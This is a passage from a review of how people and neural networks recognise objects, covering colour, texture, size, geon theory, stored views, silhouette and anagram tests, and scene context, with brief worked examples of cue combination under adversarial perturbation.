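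Earlier researchers had found no effect of colour, possibly because they chose their objects differently. In 1988, Biederman and Ju asked three judges which objects had a diagnostic colour. Tanaka and Presnell checked seven of the objects the judges had chosen, including a fork, a nail and a camera, against their own students' lists, and only the banana qualified as highly diagnostic. *The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations for colour-diagnostic objects and a marginal 0.18 for others.

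This is compatible with the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, in which switching to greyscale barely reduced accuracy. They did not measure speed, and their categories included aeroplanes, knives and ovens, which have no characteristic colour.

The colour a person sees can differ from the colour they know an object to have. In *Semantic and perceptual influences of color in object recognition*, Joseph and Proffitt (1996) separated the two with pictures such as a purple apple. Participants saw a picture briefly and decided whether it matched a word. When the word was "cherry", any confusion due to colour had to come from stored knowledge, because apples and cherries are both typically red but the picture was purple. In other trials, the picture had the typical colour of the named object. Later experiments suggest that surface colour has more influence than remembered colour. This matters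 for a defence based on attributes because an attacker can change the surface but not what people remember.

### Texture, material and real-world size

People can identify some objects by texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues' participants recognised nearly all the pictures that showed only a texture, such as a full frame of animal skin, though the researchers had kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of images from ten categories that people recognise mainly by texture, including strawberries and brain coral, and ten that they recognise mainly by shape, including clocks and hourglasses. Agreement between people was 0.80 for the textures and 0.98 for the shapes. When an object's shape is clear, smoothing away its texture has little effect on how well people recognise it.

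Material is what an object is made of, and texture is one clue to it, along with gloss and transparency. A wood-grain sticker can change the texture of a plastic object without changing its material. Material is often a poor guide to the identity of manufactured objects, since a cup may be glass, steel or paper. The children who accepted a paper comb disregarded its material as well as its function.

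Real-world size is harder to use because the eye receives only the angle an object spans, which for small angles is roughly the object's size divided by its distance. A car 4.5 metres long at 45 metres and a toy car 10 centimetres long at 1 metre both span 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The viewer must estimate distance to tell their sizes apart.

People know the usual sizes of things and recall them without trying. In 2012 Konkle and Oliva showed people pictures of two objects and asked which was larger on the screen. People answered more slowly when the object that is smaller in real life appeared larger. But a picture of a horse does not show the horse's real size, so participants could recall that size only after recognising the horse. The experiment shows that people recall size automatically, but not how much size helps them recognise things.

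### How researchers look for the attributes in use

The simplest way to find out which attributes people use is to ask them. McRae and colleagues (2005) had people list the properties of 541 living and non-living things and published feature norms recording how many people mentioned each property. Such lists mix visible properties, such as a banana being yellow, with general knowledge, such as bananas growing in warm countries. They also leave out what people cannot easily put into words, such as exactly how a banana curves. Tanaka and Presnell's time limit was meant to restrict their lists to first visual impressions, but they still needed reaction times to find out whether the listed colours mattered for recognition.

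Hebart and colleagues (2020) avoided words by showing people pictures of three objects and asking which was the odd one out. They collected about 1.46 million such choices for 1,854 objects. Their model gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension, without deciding beforehand what the dimensions are. The similarity sᵢⱼ of objects i and j is the sum, over all dimensions, of one object's score times the other's. The probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is then

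exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

Suppose a banana and a lemon each score 2 on one dimension and 1 on another, and a hammer scores 0 on both. The fruits have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the other two pairs have 0, so the model predicts that people will pick the hammer as the odd one out about 99% of the time. An algorithm adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. Hebart and colleagues ended up with 49 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, such as being metallic, being food or having a certain colour. But people compare objects they have already recognised, so a "food" dimension describes how they organise what they know, and they may not have used it to recognise the lemon.

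The Bubbles method tests recognition more directly, because it hides most of the picture. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour, 2017) used it with computer-rendered cars. The researchers covered each image with a mask that had 10 to 25 soft-edged holes in random places, showed it for 50 milliseconds and asked which of two cars it was. A program added holes when a participant was doing badly and removed them when the participant was doing well, to keep accuracy near 75%. The researchers scored each point in the image by the participant's accuracy on the trials in which that point was visible. If a point on a headlight was visible in 60 trials and the participant got 54 right, its score would be 0.9, well above the average. They compared each score with those from 1,000 random reshufflings of the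 trials to rule out luck.

Participants relied on a few regions of each car, and different people relied on different regions. The regions stayed fairly constant when the car moved, turned or changed size, but less so when the two cars looked alike. A convolutional network tested on the same images used different regions for different views. The experiments had only 22 participants and three cars, so they are weak evidence about objects in general. The Bubbles method also shows where the useful information is but not what it is. A headlight, for example, could help through its shape, brightness or position on the car.

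### Why several cues can outvote one

If people or machines can use several attributes to identify an object, an attacker who corrupts one of them may still fail. This is easiest to see with likelihood ratios. Suppose a viewer must decide whether an object on the road is a car or a pedestrian. The likelihood ratio of some evidence is the probability of seeing it if the object is a car, divided by the probability of seeing it if the object is a pedestrian. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the object is a car by this ratio to give the updated odds.

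Take invented numbers and start from even odds. The shape is 20 times as probable for a car as for a pedestrian, and the size is 10 times as probable. An attacker has altered the texture so that it now favours "pedestrian" by 50 to 1, which gives a ratio of 1/50. Then

20 × 10 × 1/50 = 4.

The odds are still 4 to 1 for "car", a probability of 80%. To reverse the answer through texture alone, the attacker would have to push the texture ratio below 1/200. That may not be difficult if the texture evidence comes from a network, since attacks can make networks extremely confident. At 99.9% confidence in "pedestrian", the ratio would be about 1/1,000, and the combined odds would be 5 to 1 for "pedestrian". A system that combines cues therefore has to limit how much any one of them can count.

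Corrupting two cues is even more effective. If the attacker also makes the size favour "pedestrian" by 10 to 1, the product is 20 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.04, or 25 to 1 for "pedestrian".

The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent once we know what the object is. If they aren't, the ratio for size must be calculated given the shape already seen. Suppose the system works out size from the same outline as shape, so that size adds no new information. The ratio for size is then 1, not 10, and the correct product is 20 × 1 × 1/50 = 0.4, which favours "pedestrian" by 5 to 2. A system that still multiplied by 10 would answer "car" with unjustified confidence. Shared measurements also make it easier to corrupt two cues at once, since a patch that breaks up the outline would spoil both.

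Psychologists study how people weigh cues by making two of them disagree slightly and seeing which one the answer moves toward. An ideal observer gives more weight to the cue with smaller errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this test to models that take both pictures and text. Two models from the Qwen family adjusted their weights almost exactly as an ideal observer would, while Phi-4-multimodal made only about a quarter of the ideal adjustment. Even ideal weighting may not stop an attack, because it relies on knowing which cue has become unreliable, and an adversarial perturbation, unlike blur, can leave the picture sharp.

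### How far networks still differ from people

Burgert and colleagues tested both networks and people on their altered photographs. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each kept.

| Viewer | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
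| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small tiles of an image leaves most of its texture in place, yet the basic ResNet-50 performed very poorly on the shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues conclude that this network depends mainly on local shape, such as the contours of small parts, and that the cue-conflict images had made it look biased towards texture. In those images, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from the whole picture had more texture than shape to use. The textures also contained colours and bits of contour.

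The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Smoothing the texture lowered the basic network's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only a fiftieth, so the network still depends on texture much more than people do. The comparison with newer networks is also uncertain, because modern training often includes altered pictures that resemble the test images. Still, CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, came close to people in every column. The old claim that people rely on shape and networks on texture no longer holds for networks in general.

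Kim and colleagues also criticise the cue-conflict score for being a ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. On their own images, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which is nearly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older images. This is partly because they chose equal numbers of categories for shape and for texture. Their images also show each cue separately, so the score does not measure which cue the network would favour when the two conflict.

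On the original cue-conflict images, vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, choose shape more often than older networks but less often than people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that the models chose shape 52.9% to 73.8% of the time when picking from a list of categories. The human average, from ten people, was 96%. Rewording the prompt moved the share of shape answers to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The test therefore partly measures how a model interprets the question.

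Newer results depend heavily on the task. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), many of 25 networks reached high accuracy on images with artificial textures, a task that requires some use of shape. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models in *BareBones*, and most still had difficulty with silhouettes. On 100 ordinary categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.55% with full pictures to 17.12% with silhouettes. On 1,160 characters from the Pokémon games, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 78.97% to 49.48%.

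Baranwal and colleagues' results include exceptions to this collapse, which they describe as universal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 27% on the Pokémon characters with or without colour and texture, and the average for 16 open models on a set of thin objects fell only from 47.5% to 46.5%. The silhouettes were at most 200 pixels across, and the researchers acknowledge that low resolution may account for some of the errors.

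The size of the gap between these models and people is unknown. Geirhos and colleagues' participants recognised silhouettes much better than the networks of the time, but they chose from only 16 categories. For human performance, *BareBones* reports that dedicated fans name about 70% of first-generation Pokémon from their outlines. The same fans score near zero on later generations, which make up most of the set, because they never learned those characters.

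## How do people use the arrangement of an object's parts?

A silhouette removes an object's colour and texture but keeps much of the layout of its parts. That layout can determine what the object is. A cup and a bucket both have a roughly cylindrical body and a curved handle, but the cup's handle joins the side and the bucket's joins the top. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) uses examples like this one in proposing that people recognise most objects by identifying a few simple solid parts and how they fit together.

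Yu and colleagues write about relations between separate objects rather than between the parts of one object. A person could be good at noticing that a cup's handle is in the wrong place but poor at noticing that the cup is in the wrong room.

### From edges to parts

In Biederman's theory, the visual system first finds edges, the places where brightness, colour or texture changes sharply, which produces something like a line drawing. It then looks for properties of the edges that he calls non-accidental, because they would rarely appear in the image by accident of viewpoint. For example, a curved edge looks straight only if the eye lines up with the curve, so a straight line in the image is good evidence of a straight edge in the world. Biederman also lists smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism and the meeting of several edges at one point.

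Lengths and angles are much less dependable. The image of a pencil gets shorter as the pencil turns towards the viewer, and people are slow and inaccurate at judging whether a line is 12 or 14 centimetres long. Yet they can name an object after seeing it for a tenth of a second.

While it detects these properties, the visual system also divides the object where its outline turns sharply inwards, such as where a handle meets a cup. It matches each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, which Biederman named geons. A geon is the volume that a flat cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The cross-section has straight or curved edges (two options). It is symmetrical under both reflection and quarter turns, symmetrical under reflection only, or asymmetrical (three options). As it moves, it keeps its size, grows, or grows and then shrinks (three options). The axis is straight or curved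 (two options). This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons.

A viewer can tell geons apart by their non-accidental properties alone. A drawing of a brick has three parallel edges along its length and an inner corner where three straight lines meet in a Y. A drawing of a cylinder has only two parallel edges and no inner corner.

The visual system then compares the geons and their relations with descriptions in memory. Psychologists call such a description, which lists parts and how they are related, a structural description. For any two geons, Biederman's version records

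- which is larger, or whether they are about equal (3 values);
- whether one is above, below or beside the other (3 values, but he estimated that this applies to only 80% of objects, so he counted 2.4);
- whether they join end to end or end to side (2 values);
- whether the join is on a long or a short surface of each geon (2 × 2 values).

That makes 3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 combinations. With 36 choices for each geon, there are 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,650, possible objects with two parts. A third part raises the number to about 154 million. Biederman estimated, generously, that a person knows 30,000 types of object, and concluded that two or three geons should be enough to identify most objects. This assumes that real objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations, which is doubtful for animals, since dogs, wolves and foxes have nearly the same parts in nearly the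 same places.

Biederman limited his theory to the initial recognition of single objects with definite boundaries. He expected people to recognise water or sand by colour and texture, and he accepted that telling a Buick from an Oldsmobile takes finer detail than geons provide.

### Missing lines and misleading lines

If a few geons are enough, people should recognise objects with most of their parts missing. Biederman and two colleagues showed 48 people line drawings of 36 objects, each for 100 milliseconds and followed by a pattern of random lines. When an object needed six or nine parts to look complete, people who saw only three or four of them still named it correctly almost 90% of the time. They could recognise an aeroplane, for example, from little more than its fuselage and two wings. The researchers usually kept the largest parts, so the result does not mean that any three parts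 would be enough.

In another experiment, Biederman and Blickle tested whether the junctions, where edges meet, matter more than the lines between them. They erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the contour in drawings of 18 objects, either at the junctions or in the middle of the lines. In the hardest condition, with 65% erased and the drawing shown for 100 milliseconds, the error rate was 54% when the junctions were missing and 31% when the same amount was missing elsewhere. With more time or more contour, the location of the gaps had only a slight effect on accuracy, although people generally still named the drawings faster when the junctions were intact. At 750 milliseconds, errors fell below 10% for both kinds of drawing, which suggests that people can fill in a missing junction if they have time.

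People are much worse at recognising a partly erased drawing when the remaining lines suggest the wrong parts. In drawings of 35 objects, Biederman and Blickle erased contours so that lines from two different parts seemed to join, as when the curve of a cup's handle ran smoothly into the rim. The median error rate for these drawings was 100%, and five seconds of viewing hardly helped. Even people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand got more than 60% wrong. When people could still work out the parts from the remaining lines, they made many errors at 100 milliseconds but named the objects accurately at longer exposures.

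The misleading drawings differed from the others in several ways at once, including altered junctions and false symmetry, so the experiment cannot show which change impaired recognition. Each group also had only six people, and Biederman was summarising work that he had not yet published in full. But the effect is very large, and it resembles the pattern described earlier for adversarial images, where people coped well with conspicuous masks but badly with smaller changes that redrew the object.

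None of this shows that people use Biederman's 36 geons. He acknowledged that his experiments did not test that set or the idea that the number of parts is limited. Other theories in which parts or junctions matter could explain the same results.

### Keeping track of which part is where

A system that uses parts and relations has to record which relation belongs to which part. Suppose a network has one unit each for "arc", "cylinder", "above" and "below", and all four are active. The object could be a bucket, with the arc above the cylinder, or an odd object with the cylinder above the arc. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A separate unit for every combination would solve it, but would require an enormous number of units.

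Hummel and Biederman used timing instead, in a network described in *Dynamic Binding* (1990) and more fully in 1992. The input is the set of edges in a line drawing. Small groups of edges activate units for corners and for axes of symmetry and parallelism, which in turn activate units for the attributes and relations of geons. Units that describe the same part fire at the same moment, separately from the units for other parts. For a bucket, "arc" fires with "above", and a moment later "cylinder" fires with "below". For a cup, each part fires with "beside". Units in later layers respond to these combinations, and a final unit collects them over a short period to identify the object.

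The binding lasts only as long as the units fire together, so the same "above" unit can serve for every object. *Human Image Understanding*, Biederman's report to the US Air Force on research it had funded, describes errors caused by accidental synchrony, a characteristic weakness of this method. When there are too many parts, two of them can fire at the same time, and the network can no longer tell which attributes belong to which part. Biederman suggested that this could help explain why people need attention. The network shows that binding by timing can work, but it isn't evidence that the brain does it. It also started from line drawings, so it didn't have to do the difficult job of finding an object's edges in a photograph.

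### Stored views instead of parts

Michael Tarr, Heinrich Bülthoff and others argued that people remember how an object looked from several directions and recognise it by matching what they see to the nearest remembered views, or to a view in between. On this view-based account, people don't need a description of the object's parts.

The two theories make different predictions about rotation. If people use geons, they should recognise an object almost as well after it is turned, as long as the same geons and relations stay visible. If they use stored views, they should do worse the further the object turns from a view they know.

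Experiments with familiar objects seemed to favour geons, but they cannot decide between the theories because, as Biederman accepted, people may already have stored a description of each view of a familiar object. In work by Bartram that Biederman cites, people who had named the same pictures over several rounds were equally fast whether an object reappeared in the same view or a new one. Biederman's own laboratory found the same in four experiments.

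Unfamiliar objects are a better test. In 1992, Bülthoff and Edelman taught people to recognise objects such as wires bent like twisted paper clips from two views 75 degrees apart. People made the fewest errors on new views between the two, more on views beyond them, and most when the object was turned about a different axis. This pattern is consistent with people interpolating between remembered views.

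Biederman and Gerhardstein replied in 1993 that bent wires are a poor test of geon theory, because they all have the same kind of parts and differ only in exact angles and lengths. With objects that had distinctive geons, they found that rotation impaired recognition only slightly. Tarr and colleagues tested single geons in 1998 and still found that people did worse after a rotation. How much worse people do seems to depend on the objects and on how similar the alternatives are, which neither theory in its pure form explains well.

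Several researchers therefore proposed that people use both methods. Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996) suggested that people build a structural description only of objects they attend to, and have a faster, view-like representation of the rest. In a later experiment they ran with Cooper, people who had attended to a picture were afterwards quicker to name both that picture and its mirror image, while people who had ignored a picture were quicker to name only the identical picture. Foster and Gilson (2002) found that people's ability to tell new objects apart was well described as the sum of two contributions, one from differences in the objects' parts, which hardly depended on the view, and another that did depend on the view.

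A person who relied entirely on stored views would still distinguish a cup from a bucket, because the handle appears in a different place in the picture. So being sensitive to arrangement does not by itself show that people represent a relation such as "on the side of" separately from the parts it connects.

### Rearranged silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, compared people with VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made two sets of images from six black silhouettes that the network could classify: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one set, they moved the parts around, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local outline. In the other, they left the parts in place and gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw each set, mixed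 with ordinary silhouettes, and wrote down what each picture showed.

| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, no time limit | VGG-19, correct label among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth outline | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

People and VGG-19 each failed on the pictures that the other recognised. VGG-19 classified some of the sawtooth silhouettes as poodles and other curly-haired dogs, presumably because the jagged edge looked like fur.

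The scoring somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the network and people. The network got five guesses, while people got one. Its probability for the correct label also fell by more than half, on average, when the parts moved, so the rearrangement did affect it. A person who declines to call rearranged violin parts a violin may still have recognised the parts. One participant reported seeing "some pieces of a broken guitar".

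People did poorly here, yet in an experiment by Burgert and colleagues they kept 96.5% of their accuracy on photographs cut into nine tiles and shuffled. The difference is probably that a photographic tile may contain a whole head, with its fur and eyes, while a fragment of a silhouette contains only a piece of outline. People depend heavily on the right arrangement only when the pieces are not informative enough on their own.

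Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a gentler change on silhouettes of animals. They cut each animal in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. An altered bear still has a bear's head and legs, but they face in opposite directions. The change reduced people's accuracy but had little effect on that of convolutional networks. Making the networks more brain-like in design or training did not make them respond as people did. The method does not work on shapes with left-right symmetry, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

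### A moved handle and a stretched one

Convolutional networks learn some of what Biederman's theory requires. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained only to label photographs became highly sensitive to non-accidental properties. The networks also predicted people's shape judgements on several sets of test images. But these are properties of edges, and a network can detect that two lines are parallel without detecting how a handle is positioned on a cup.

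Malhotra, Dujmović, Hummel and Bowers (2023) tested relations more directly by comparing relational changes with metric ones. Sliding a cup's handle two centimetres down its side is a metric change, because the handle is still on the side. Moving it the same distance from the side to the rim changes the relation. When the researchers controlled the size of the changes, the number of changed relations best predicted people's responses. The networks were about equally sensitive to both kinds of change.

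Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people care about relations between parts simply because relations help tell categories apart. If so, training should make a network sensitive to them too. They trained networks on objects that only a relation could distinguish. The networks learned that relation but did not become more sensitive to relations in general. The researchers concluded that people treat a changed relation as a change to the solid object shown in the image, and that learning to assign labels does not teach a network to do this.

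### Visual anagrams

The networks in these comparisons were mostly convolutional. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models, including many transformers, which can compare distant regions of an image directly. Each pair of test images uses the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other.

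To make a pair, the researchers used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator calculated one correction to make the picture more like a wolf in the first arrangement and another to make it more like an elephant in the second, and the program combined the two. The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A model scored a point only if it named both pictures in a pair correctly, so random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that only recognised the tiles would give both pictures the same label and score nothing.

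| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both pictures in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (sees only small patches) | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many of the earlier experiments, scored 16.7%. EVA-CLIP G/14, another transformer trained with captions, matched SigLIP's 77.8%. The best models scored close to the human participants, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then chose from nine icons. The old finding that networks ignore arrangement therefore no longer holds for the best vision models, although a network can still classify ordinary photographs accurately while largely ignoring the arrangement of parts.

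The good scores seem to come from comparing distant parts of the picture. The score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 draw only on patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked those nearby patches and kept the distant ones. BagNet-33, which processes regions no more than 33 pixels across, did little better than chance, so the lines where tiles meet probably don't reveal the answer.

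It is less clear why some transformers learn this and others do not. Doshi and colleagues point to the training objective, since models trained without labels or with captions did best. But these models also differ in the pictures they were trained on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

Adversarial training made little or no difference to anagram scores, though it made networks rely more on shape than texture in the cue-conflict test. A network can evidently become harder to attack without getting better at using arrangement. Models with high anagram scores tended to be less affected by random noise (a correlation of 0.81), but noise is a much weaker test than an attack designed to fool the model.

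A high score still does not mean that a model represents objects the way people may. Doshi and colleagues note that their test concerns the layout of the whole object, not how a model combines parts. A model could do well by learning the overall layout of a wolf, much as the view-based account proposes, without separately representing that the head is in front of the body.

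## How do the surrounding objects help people recognise a thing?

In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer tested whether a scene affects what people take an object to be. He showed people a line drawing of a scene for a few seconds, then a single object for 20 to 120 milliseconds, and asked them to identify the object. They did best when it belonged in the scene, worst when it did not, and in between when they had seen no scene. Some of the unsuitable objects looked like suitable ones. A teaching sheet by ShortCutsTV (2017) gives the example of a rounded American mailbox, which has an outline similar to a loaf of bread, shown after a kitchen.

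So people recognised objects less well after seeing the wrong scene than after seeing no scene. But Palmer's participants saw the scene first and had time to think about what a kitchen might contain, whereas people on a street see an object and its surroundings at the same time.

### Five relations between an object and its scene

In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed people an object within a scene for a single glance. They proposed that just five relations distinguish a coherent scene from a display of unrelated objects, and used a fire hydrant to illustrate a violation of each.

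- **Support:** most objects rest on something. The hydrant floats in the air.
- **Interposition:** a solid object hides what is behind it. The lines of a building run straight through the hydrant.
- **Probability:** some objects are likely in a given scene and others are not. The hydrant is in a kitchen.
- **Position:** an object that is likely in a scene also has its usual places there. The hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
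- **Size:** objects have familiar sizes relative to one another. The hydrant looks bigger than a building.

A viewer could notice a violation of support or interposition without knowing what the object was, but the other three violations depend on its identity. If vision worked strictly in stages, it would separate the surfaces, then identify each object, and only then compare the objects with one another. In that case, the viewer would notice a wrong position or size too late for it to affect recognition.

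To test how an object's relation to its scene affects recognition, Biederman and two co-workers drew 42 objects on transparent sheets and laid them over 17 background drawings to make 247 scenes. Ninety-six students each read a name, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second point. A dot then appeared among random lines, and the students had to say whether the named object had been at that spot. They missed 24.9% of the objects that were in a normal relation to the scene and 45.0% of those that violated one or more of the normal relations.

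People might miss more objects simply because they become more reluctant to say yes. The researchers therefore also calculated d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell presence from absence:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Hits are the share of "yes" answers when the object was there, and false alarms are the share when it was not. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Subtracting z(false alarms) from z(hits) gives d′, which is 0 when the person cannot tell whether the object was there. The d′ fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14 with one violation, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three.

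Some of the five relations mattered more than others. After corrections for the objects' size, centrality and camouflage, d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for improbable objects, 1.24 for missing support, 1.05 for a wrong position and 0.61 for a wrong size. Interposition violations did not lower d′ (1.77), although lines running through an object ought to confuse any system that begins by separating surfaces. A hydrant on a mailbox was at least as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen, so people were apparently using more than a list of things that belong in a street.

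People detected the normal objects in a scene just as well when another object was out of place. In one picture, for example, a hydrant stands normally on the pavement while a giant sofa floats over the street. Biederman and colleagues concluded that viewers had understood the scene, and that this understanding either made the misplaced object harder to detect or didn't help them detect it.

In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear, and had to say whether it violated any of the relations. After 150 milliseconds they caught 88% of the violations and wrongly reported one for 10.3% of the normal objects. Interposition was again the exception, with many more misses than the other relations. People can therefore notice very quickly that an object doesn't fit, at least when they already know what it is. Detectors of inconsistent scenes imitate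 this ability, but noticing that an object doesn't fit is different from using the scene to work out what it is.

### Seeing the object or guessing it

In the first experiment, participants read an object's name before they saw the scene. Someone who has just read "fire hydrant" and glimpses a kitchen may answer "no" without seeing much of the object. Participants did show this tendency, giving fewer false alarms for objects that were unlikely in the scene. The researchers tried to compensate by using unlikely names equally often when the object was present and when it was absent, but this balances the names only over the whole experiment. To measure how well people see unlikely objects, one has to compare the hits and false alarms for unlikely names alone.

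Averaging false alarms across likely and unlikely objects can make a bias in answering look like a difference in perception. Suppose a viewer sees both kinds of object equally well but says "yes" more readily to likely names. With invented figures of 75% hits and 25% false alarms for likely names, sensitivity (d′) is 0.674 + 0.674 = 1.35. With 55% hits and 11% false alarms for unlikely names, it is 0.126 + 1.227 = 1.35 again. The viewer misses 25% of the likely objects and 45% of the unlikely ones, much as the students did, even though sensitivity is the same. If a researcher uses the average false-alarm rate of 18% for both, d′ becomes about 1.6 for likely objects and 1.0 for unlikely ones.

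*Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 1998) reports four experiments on whether people detect objects better when they belong in the scene. With the procedure used in earlier studies, they again did. When the procedure controlled for bias, the advantage disappeared. In the last two experiments, people also learned the object's name only after the scene had gone. In one of these, they detected objects better when the objects did not belong. In the other, they chose which of two objects had been in the scene, and did equally well whether or not the object belonged there.

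This badly weakens the evidence on probability but is less clearly a problem for the other relations. "Fire hydrant" is a likely name for a street scene whether the hydrant stands on the pavement or on a mailbox, so a bias towards likely names cannot explain why the hydrant is harder to detect on the mailbox. Knowing the name in advance might explain it, though, by leading people to attend to the pavement. They would then have missed the hydrant on the mailbox because they were attending to the wrong place, not because the mailbox made it harder to recognise.

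Davenport and Potter (2004) pasted objects into colour photographs, showed each picture for 80 milliseconds and asked people to type what the object was. People were more accurate with a priest in a church than with a priest on a football field. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen repeated the experiment in Italian with 12 participants, who named 77.4% of the objects correctly in a fitting scene and 56.0% in an unfitting one (*The influence of scene context on object recognition is independent of attentional focus*, 2013). *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) also reports better recognition in fitting scenes, in a study that included objects seen from awkward angles.

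Colour photographs also have a weakness, because an object that fits its scene often looks like the background, as a sandcastle looks like a beach. Munneke and colleagues therefore made grey pictures in which the fitting and unfitting objects had roughly the same shape, such as a street with either a streetlight or a living-room lamp. Fourteen people named 63.0% of the fitting objects and 49.7% of the unfitting ones. In later experiments, the advantage remained whether the researchers told people to attend to the object or to the background.

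People can guess in a naming task too. Someone who can tell only that an object is a lamp will probably call it a streetlight if it is in a street. That answer is right for the streetlight and wrong for the living-room lamp. If people guessed this way on 13.3% of the trials, guessing would account for the whole difference.

Whether this counts as seeing or guessing is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the viewer has used the scene to find the right name, which is all that the theory of Yu and colleagues requires. The theory doesn't depend on where in the brain this happens. But a viewer who relies on the scene in this way will misidentify an object that really is out of place.

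An object may even be harder to perceive when it suits the scene. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people. Participants took longer to detect changes to objects that suited the scene, and they discriminated those objects less accurately in a task designed to exclude bias. The experiments tested a prediction from theories in which the brain devotes most of its processing to what it did not expect. The results need not contradict the naming experiments, because a person can name a toaster in a kitchen from very little detail but may need more to notice that it has changed.

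### How a scene might suggest its objects

In 2004, Moshe Bar proposed an explanation of how a scene could help people identify the objects in it before they have recognised any of them. In his account, the brain processes a coarse, blurred version of the image before the fine detail and uses it to make two guesses at once. One is about the setting, say a bathroom, and brings to mind the things that bathrooms usually contain. The other is about the object, whose blurred outline might fit a hairdryer, a drill or a pistol. Only the hairdryer fits both guesses, so it becomes the leading candidate, which the later detail confirms or corrects. Bar assigned the guess about the setting to the parahippocampal cortex and the guess about the object to the prefrontal cortex, with the two combined in the part of the temporal lobe that deals with object recognition.

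The findings of Munneke and colleagues fit this account, because a coarse impression of the whole scene should need little attention. The title of a conference poster by Gayet, Gandolfo and Peelen (2024), *Object-selective cortex incorporates predictions from scene context to aid object recognition*, places the scene's influence in the brain areas that respond to objects. Neither result shows that the blurred image takes the route Bar described.

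Eye movements suggest that surrounding objects may influence recognition later than he supposed. In 1990 De Graef, Christiaens and d'Ydewalle recorded where people looked while they explored drawings of scenes. People's first look at an object lasted longer if it was improbable or wrongly placed, but only after they had looked at several other things. A longer look may also just mean that the object was interesting.

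A simpler model treats a scene like a word and its objects like letters. Recognising a word makes its letters easier to recognise, and in the same way an active unit for "kitchen" would make "kettle" easier to recognise. But *Object Identification in Context*, a review of this research, points out that if spatial relations matter, as Biederman and colleagues found, the network must also record where each object is. This is the binding problem again, for whole objects instead of parts. A unit for "street" that merely activates "hydrant" and "mailbox" would respond the same way if the hydrant were on top of the mailbox.

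The psychologist Melissa Võ extends the comparison with language further in her work on "scene grammar". A scene's semantics concerns which objects belong in it, and its syntax concerns where they go. A Vision Sciences Society programme (2022) summarises her view that people learn how objects are typically arranged, such as soap on a sink, and that certain "anchor objects" guide search, perception and memory. The sink is an anchor because it is large, stays in place and helps people find smaller things. A kitchen therefore has a layered structure, with groups of objects around the sink, the stove and the table.

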